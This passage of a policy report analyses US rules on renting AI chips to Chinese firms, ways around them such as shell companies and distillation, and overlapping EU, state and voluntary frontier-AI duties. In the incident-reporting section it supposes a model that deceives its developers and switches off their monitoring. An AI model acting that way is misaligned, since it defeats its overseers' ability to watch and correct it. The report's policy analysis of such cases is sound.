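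Splitting the chips between two sites wouldn't necessarily keep the Norwegian company below the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as one. If the company put 400 of the chips in Sweden and connected the two sites in this way, it would still exceed the threshold. It would also need a licence if it bought all the chips for European customers and rented 800 of them to the Shanghai company a year later.

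Chinese companies can exceed the threshold when they rent chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people. This exemption spares online shops and social media, but the same chips can also train language models, so somebody has to check what the customer does with them.

An additional rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters in the United States. The rule applies whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add countries to the list. It also warns that if governments tolerate evasion, it may respond with measures such as import restrictions.

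Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is legally awkward because no chip moves when a data centre keeps serving an existing customer. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The threat is still strong in practice, since a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

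The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, and comments are open until 19 January. Even before it took effect, Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity abroad in early November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Nvidia had already told its cloud partners abroad that at least 51% of their customers must be non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. After the rule came out, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

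### What a customer can do just below the threshold

A Chinese company could rent 757 H200s, or 333 of the newer B200s, without taking a data centre over the threshold, as long as the site had no other Chinese customers. Running at half their peak 16-bit speed, the 757 H200s would perform about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a day and need about three years to train the Paris company's model. If the model used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take about 111 days. That model would probably be less capable, but still useful.

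The company could also skip most of the training and use the chips to run an open-weight model. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 757 H200s could produce about 94,000 tokens a second from a model the size of the Paris one, enough for 16 million 500-token answers a day.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long, so a company can do the same total amount of computing with fewer chips by running them longer. It could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, which would give it 7,000 chips without taking any provider over the threshold. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, because the sites would need fast connections and might then count as linked. But it could run ten experiments at once, or serve ten groups of users. Tan warns that companies could divide training across several data centres to hide how much computing they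 do in total.

### Software as a substitute for chips

A company with more efficient software needs fewer chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that open-weight models that use computing power efficiently became more popular as American export controls tightened. The controls may have encouraged this, but such models also save money for companies that can buy all the chips they want.

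A developer that distills another company's model benefits from computing that someone else paid for, and it needs little access to do so. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had improved several small open models using about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its R1 model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the Paris model could write that many in a month on about a dozen H200s running at a tenth of their peak speed. Officials who count chips would not notice, and a customer could spread the requests over hundreds of accounts.

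Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale with Anthropic's best model in a post on X in July, according to Caijing. He made the claim about the chips in Thailand in the same post. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that the country's progress in AI came from self-reliance and openness, and that Beijing opposed turning technology into a political issue. Closing one gap may not be enough. If both accusations are true, Moonshot combined rented American chips with the answers of an American model, and the November rule addresses only the chips.

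Distillation works best for catching up, because the new model learns what an older one can already do. The developer still needs a good model to start from, and open weights provide one. A company that downloads a model close to the frontier and distils a few missing skills into it can avoid most of the cost of training, but will find it hard to take the lead this way.

### How much delay a chip limit buys

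Because software keeps improving, a limit on chips delays a developer rather than stopping it for good. A simple formula gives the length of the delay. Suppose a developer would have used an amount of compute C, and a new rule leaves it with C/k. If better algorithms double what each unit of compute can achieve every d months, then after t months the developer's smaller supply is worth:

(C/k) × 2^(t/d)

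The delay is over when this equals C. That happens when 2^(t/d) = k, so:

t = d × log2(k)

Each halving of the developer's compute therefore adds d months.

If the 2,300 chips INF Tech rented match the B200, their combined TPP is 82.8 million, or 6.9 times the new threshold. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the middle estimate from Ho and colleagues, limiting the company to the threshold amount would delay it by 8 × log2(6.9), or about 22 months. Their full range of 5 to 14 months per doubling gives a delay of 14 to 39 months.

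Tan argues that INF Tech's chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the very largest models, but 2,300 B200s running at half their peak speed could train the Paris model in about 160 days, so losing them would matter.

The formula makes several assumptions that can exaggerate the delay. It assumes that the company won't train for longer, although a one-month run on the original chips would take just under seven months on the smaller number. It also assumes that the company can't add chips from elsewhere. If its supply doubled every g months, perhaps because Chinese factories were making more, the delay would be:

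t = log2(k) / (1/d + 1/g)

If g is six months, which roughly matches the growth in compute behind notable models, INF Tech's delay would fall from 22 months to less than ten. Distillation would shorten it further.

The formula also leaves out factors that put the restricted company at a disadvantage. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a company with few chips may improve its algorithms more slowly than its rivals. Many past improvements also helped large models far more than small ones. By the time the company reaches its target, its competitors will have advanced further.

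The formula works poorly for a whole country. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. With k at 20 and d at eight months, the formula puts Chinese models almost three years behind, but EconoTimes reports that senators cited estimates of six to nine months in a November letter to the Commerce Department. Rentals, smuggling and distillation probably explain some of the difference. American companies also spend much of their compute on serving customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in compute owned. The formula is best for comparing policies, such as whether halving a threshold is worth another d months at most. It shouldn't be used to predict when China will catch up.

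### Four kinds of gap

The rental gap lasted because no rule covered the activity. Other gaps have different causes and need different remedies.

| Kind of gap | Case | Possible remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute at another layer | A developer that can't get chips trains on another model's answers | Model companies limit accounts and look for bulk copying | Honest heavy users face more checks |
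| No means of verification | Megaspeed's servers may or may not have stayed in Malaysia | Location checks and inspections | Money, staff and less privacy for buyers |
| Nobody responsible | A Chinese company rents chips in Virginia | A law that gives an agency authority over the rental | More paperwork and lost sales for American providers |
| Rules that start before the tools they need | The EU's duties on high-risk AI were due to begin before the standards existed | Start the duties only when the tools are ready | The public waits longer for protection |

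The November rule didn't close the gap for data centres in Virginia. A sale of chips to a company inside the United States isn't an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has little power over what happens in American data centres. Tan thinks that some Chinese companies probably rent there already, but that most prefer other countries because the US government can monitor domestic data centres more easily. Now that renting in other countries is harder, they have more reason to rent in the United States.

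The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not. Even if it became law, the Act would allow the bureau to write rules but not require it to.

A remedy for one kind of gap can be useless for another. More inspectors would not help in Virginia, because they would have no rule to enforce. A new law would not have helped investigators find out where Megaspeed's servers went.

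### What it costs to screen customers

Almost every proposal for controlling rentals depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are. A provider would ask for a company's legal name, headquarters and owners, trace the owners up to the ultimate parent, and check all of them against government lists. It would do this again when ownership changed or use rose sharply. The January rule on H200s already requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

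Checking every customer would be expensive and intrusive, since most customers who rent a few chips are students or small businesses. Tan suggests focusing on companies linked to the American blacklist and on customers whose use exceeds a set amount. That would make screening fairly cheap. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 757 H200s costs about $20 million a year, and providers usually investigate a customer before signing a contract that large anyway.

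A determined customer can avoid scrutiny by splitting an order among shell companies. Ten companies with $2 million contracts might each escape a close look, and if they were registered in a country that keeps company ownership secret, each could appear to have a different owner. Competing providers don't normally share customer lists. A government could collect and compare the lists, but it would then hold a lot of confidential information about companies that had done nothing wrong.

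Screening also can't show what a customer is computing. Providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they are technically able to. Without reading any data, they could infer that thousands of chips running together at a steady load for weeks are probably training a model. That would help enforce the exemption for recommender systems, but training a large recommender may produce a very similar pattern.

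Much of the cost of the November rule falls outside the United States and China. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, and that the share could reach 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Banks from the region are the largest known lenders to these projects. American operators may take over some of the space, because companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the extra licence for the five countries. Local operators could turn to Chinese chips instead, though few are available for export now.

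Closing the rental route also has a security drawback. A provider can disconnect a customer in Shanghai within minutes, which nobody can do with smuggled chips. If Chinese companies replace rented chips with smuggled or domestic ones, the United States will know less about what they are doing and have less power to stop it. Once Washington cuts off rentals, it also can no longer use the threat of doing so as leverage, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths again. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January.

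Supporters of the rule can reply that being able to cut off access gives no protection if nobody ever does it, and that Chinese companies have meanwhile been training some of their best models on these chips. The bureau will review each application under the remote-access test individually, so it could compromise by letting some rentals continue if the provider caps them and reports how much the customer uses. Data centres with existing Chinese customers will need its answer by 17 February.

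## Overlaps: when several rules govern the same thing

Some overlapping rules make a company do the same work twice. Others conflict, so a company that obeys one rule breaks another or defeats its purpose. But overlap can be useful, because officials enforcing one law may catch a danger that those enforcing another miss. Anyone who wants to simplify AI regulation has to distinguish these cases, or they may remove a useful safeguard along with the duplicated work.

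### Four sets of duties for one company

Consider a large American developer that sells its models in Europe, California and New York. Its best model exceeds every compute threshold. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice and joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies, dated 29 September 2026.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to have controls that monitor its frontier models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

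The companies agreed on dates in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

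The table compares the Accord with the safety chapter of the EU code and with the two state laws, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Subject | EU code of practice | California | New York, from January 2027 | White House Accord | Can one document serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk plan | Full plan to the AI Office, public summary if needed | Published plan, reviewed yearly | As California, but "in detail" | Minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 | Mostly |
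| Report on a new model | To the AI Office before release | Published by the release date | As California | None | Yes for the two states, partly for the EU |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None to any government | No |
| Risks from internal use | Unclear | Summary every three months | As California | Controls apply during training too | Yes for the two states |
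| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required, but the company must disclose any | As California | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Partly |

The risk plan is the easiest to reuse across these rules. Both states list the same ten subjects in nearly the same words, so a plan written for New York should satisfy California too. The company could also start from its European plan. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a safety framework that marks which parts come from the EU code, and a lawyer could add whatever the states require. However, the states require the plan to be on a public website, with secrets removed, while the EU requires a public summary only when it would help to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

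Both states can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published plan, by up to $1 million per violation in California. If the company combined the documents by copying the Accord's control standards into that plan, two state attorneys general could enforce a promise it had made voluntarily to the White House. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the documents separate and accept the duplication.

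Incident reports are the hardest to combine, because the laws define an incident differently. Suppose an AI agent built on the company's model shuts down a regional power network, causing $300 million in damage and no injuries. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that the code requires a report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Neither state would require one, because the damage is below $1 billion.

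Suppose a model deceives its developers during ordinary work and switches off their monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe but harms nobody. Both states require a report. The EU probably doesn't, because its definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm.

Even when an incident must be reported under every set of rules, the company can use the same investigation for each but must write separate reports. California's form requires a "short and plain statement". The EU code's requirements include the chain of events and the root cause, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

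Outside checks overlap less than they seem to, because the EU's evaluators test the model while the Accord's auditor examines the company's controls. One firm could do both, but a report on only one wouldn't be enough. New York considered requiring an audit but dropped the idea, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Both states also ask for summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies to one online portal for these summaries and for incident reports. It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover models used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that if they do, signatories of the code will have to test such models for the ability to automate AI research.

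### How a ban on Huawei kept Americans out of standards meetings

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to give Huawei almost any product, software or technology covered by the export rules. This included unpublished technical information that they could send to most other Chinese companies without a licence.

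US export controls on Huawei caused trouble in standards committees, where engineers from rival companies explain unpublished ideas to one another. An American engineer who told a working group how her company measured errors might have made an unlicensed export if a Huawei employee was in the room. Some American companies told their engineers to say little or stay away. Huawei's engineers kept attending, so controls meant to weaken the company gave it more influence over the standards its competitors would have to follow.

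The US government noticed the problem quickly but was slow to solve it. In May 2019, a temporary licence allowed companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards. The Commerce Department dropped that permission in August and published an advisory opinion instead, which left companies to work out which remarks counted as exports.

In June 2020 the US Commerce Department let Americans share technology with Huawei and its affiliates without a licence to develop or revise a standard, provided the technology was subject only to the lightest export controls. By then the department had also put several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, on its Entity List, and an American on an AI standards committee could still need a licence to share technology with them. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to every organisation on the list and added software. It revised the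 rule again in 2024.

The general exemption therefore came roughly 40 months after the original ban. It probably did little harm to security, because participants normally intend to publish the resulting standard, and the exemption doesn't let anybody hand over the design of an advanced AI chip. The damage from the delay is harder to judge. Industry groups and senators complained at the time, but nobody seems to have counted how many Americans stayed away or identified which standards came out differently.

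### A medical device with several safety nets

The Paris company's stroke software falls under EU medical device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules. Device law requires evidence that the product is safe and works on patients. It has no detailed rules on training data because it covers everything from scalpels to pacemakers, but the AI Act requires that data to be suitable and representative. If the company had tested its software in two hospitals that used the same scanner, the data rules would give an assessor another reason to ask how the software performs elsewhere.

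The two laws can also back each other up in a factory. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, consider AI that inspects high-risk devices such as heart valves for defects. Manufacturers often use this formula to decide how many defective items to test:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

The formula applies when the system must catch every defect in the test. For 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of defects, the test needs 299 defective items (n = 299). If between a quarter and a half of the test items are defective, as the paper recommends, the manufacturer needs 598 to 1,196 items in total. But 299 scratches from one production line would satisfy the formula and still show little about how well the system detects cracks from another. The AI Act's data rules could expose that weakness, if they apply. The paper assumes they do, because neither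 law expressly mentions such inspection systems.

A backup check is only useful if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. If two independent assessors each miss a serious fault one time in five, both will miss it one time in 25. A single assessor who reads the same file under both laws may still miss it close to one time in five. EU law encourages the use of a single assessor, since a device maker can keep one set of technical documents and have one notified body check compliance with both laws. This saves a lot of work but loses some of the protection that a second, independent assessor would provide.

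The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components, exempts medical devices, so it doesn't apply to the stroke software, but it can apply to the equipment around the software. A hospital might send its scans through a network gateway that the maker sells as ordinary office equipment. An attacker who broke into the gateway could block or alter the scans without touching the medical device. Since September 2026 the gateway's maker has had to report, within 24 hours, any flaw that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 the gateway itself will have to meet security requirements. The law's standards come from a separate programme, in which Nannini and colleagues count 17 for products such as routers and operating systems.

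Some products, such as recruitment software, fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. If the maker meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and documents this properly, the law treats the product as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. The stroke software can't use this shortcut because medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act.

The amendments of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for device makers and let the Commission trim those that device law already imposes, but otherwise did little to simplify the overlap. The Commission could safely start by trimming duplicate record-keeping. It should be more careful with the AI Act's data rules, because device law has no close equivalent.

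### Matching tables

The simplest way to deal with duties that repeat across rules is to write down where they correspond. NIST publishes tables, called crosswalks, that match its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001. Under the framework, for example, an organisation should make clear who is responsible for AI risks, which clause 5.3 of the ISO standard also covers. A company that has already assigned these roles can use the same evidence for both. It would still have to plan and record the internal audits that clause 9.2 requires.

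Researchers have made similar tables for EU law. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) matches the parts of its testing method to articles of the AI Act and measures in the code of practice. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, written with Microsoft, proposes a map with two axes. One shows how detailed a document is, from international declarations down to technical standards, and the other shows its subject, such as transparency. Policymakers can use the map to look for possible duplicates in crowded squares and possible gaps in empty ones.

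A table that matches two documents shows that they cover the same subject, but they may still demand different things. For example, a table would put ISO/IEC 42001 beside the AI Act's rules on risk management, although the two define risk differently. A table also has no legal force unless a regulator agrees to accept the evidence.

### Accepting other countries' tests

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a test or certificate from another country. A partial model is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which lets regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan rely on one audit of a manufacturer's quality management. The Paris company could use it to avoid several separate audits. American officials would still review the stroke software itself, and the EU does not accept the audit in place of its own.

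These arrangements depend on trust, which can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for medical devices after wider political talks with Switzerland collapsed. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels, even though their products were no less safe.

Recognizing another regulator's approval can also spread its mistakes. Aviation regulators around the world relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. Full recognition would be riskier for AI models, because there is no agreed test for most of their dangerous abilities.

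California and New York have a more limited version. Either state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer can then follow the federal rules, and breaking them counts as breaking state law. New York requires developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities, but California doesn't. The Accord couldn't qualify as written, because it doesn't require companies to report incidents to a government.

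### Overriding state law

Congress could remove the overlap between state laws by passing a law that overrides them (pre-emption). The president generally can't do this alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that his December 2025 order on state AI laws doesn't change that.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long-term ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Many senators objected that the ban would have stopped the states from acting without providing any federal protection instead. Congress has still not agreed on a replacement, and *The Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, is a discussion draft.

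California's SB 53 likewise overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, can't require an extra safety plan from OpenAI. This is easier to defend than the federal ban was, because California imposed its own duties on developers.

If a federal law set a minimum, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and companies would still face different rules. If it set a maximum, companies would have one rule, but states could not strengthen it if Congress set it too low.

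### What compliance costs

Most published figures are forecasts. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A company with no quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

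The total is therefore €9,000 to €14,500 for a company that already has a quality management system, and €202,000 to €344,500 for one that doesn't, more than 20 times as much. The Paris company is in the cheaper group because device law already requires it to manage quality. Adding up the cost of each law separately would greatly overstate what the overlap costs the company.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used figures from the study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that many companies already did much of what the Act required. Neither side could observe real costs, and the estimates predate ChatGPT and the final text of the Act.

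The evidence on the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is better because economists could compare companies before and after it took effect. Demirer and colleagues found that, two years on, European companies stored 26% less data than similar American ones, as if the law had made data about 20% more expensive. But storing less personal data was part of the law's aim, so not all of this reduction is waste. The study also measured the effect of only one law, so it provides little evidence about the cost of adding a second law that repeats it.

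Nobody has published a measurement of what the four sets of duties cost a leading AI developer. Measuring this would require staff-time records that separate shared work, such as testing a model, from work done for only one regulator. The burden almost certainly falls more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose the extra work takes 50 people at $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.1% for one with $20 billion.

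Companies that build on these models may have more reason to complain. Nannini and colleagues examine how the AI Act fits with eight other sets of EU rules. For example, a company that sells an AI agent to screen job applicants has to deal with both the Act's high-risk duties and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

### One authority or several?

A single AI authority could hire the experts a dozen agencies now compete for. A developer would report each incident once, and the same officials could compare its chip purchases, its models and the products built on them. They would be less likely to give contradictory orders, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Huawei while the government wanted Americans to lead on standards.

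People who favor having several authorities reply that somebody judging the stroke software needs to understand strokes as well as AI. They argue that a single AI authority would either duplicate the medical regulator's staff or make worse decisions, and that its mistakes would be harder to correct. When the American aviation regulator was slow to ground the 737 MAX, China, the EU and others grounded it first.

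When there are several authorities, they can also try different rules. In a few years, for example, New York's shorter deadline may show whether early incident reports are more useful or just less complete. The usual objection is that companies will look for the most lenient regulator. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal supervisor with a reputation for leniency, and it nearly collapsed within a year. But Britain had put most of its financial supervision under one authority, which failed to prevent the collapse of Northern Rock in the same crisis. Parliament later split that authority in two.

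These cases suggest that the number of regulators matters less than whether each has enough staff and clear responsibilities. They come from banking and aviation, where regulators had decades of experience and agreed measurements, so they are only a rough guide for AI.

The strongest argument for centralisation concerns information, and governments could act on it while still letting each authority make its own decisions. A developer could submit one detailed incident report to a shared portal, which would forward it to each authority whose legal test it met. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point of this kind for cybersecurity incidents. For AI, the two states and the EU would first have to agree on a common form. They would also need to protect the portal well, because it would hold descriptions of how the most capable models had failed.
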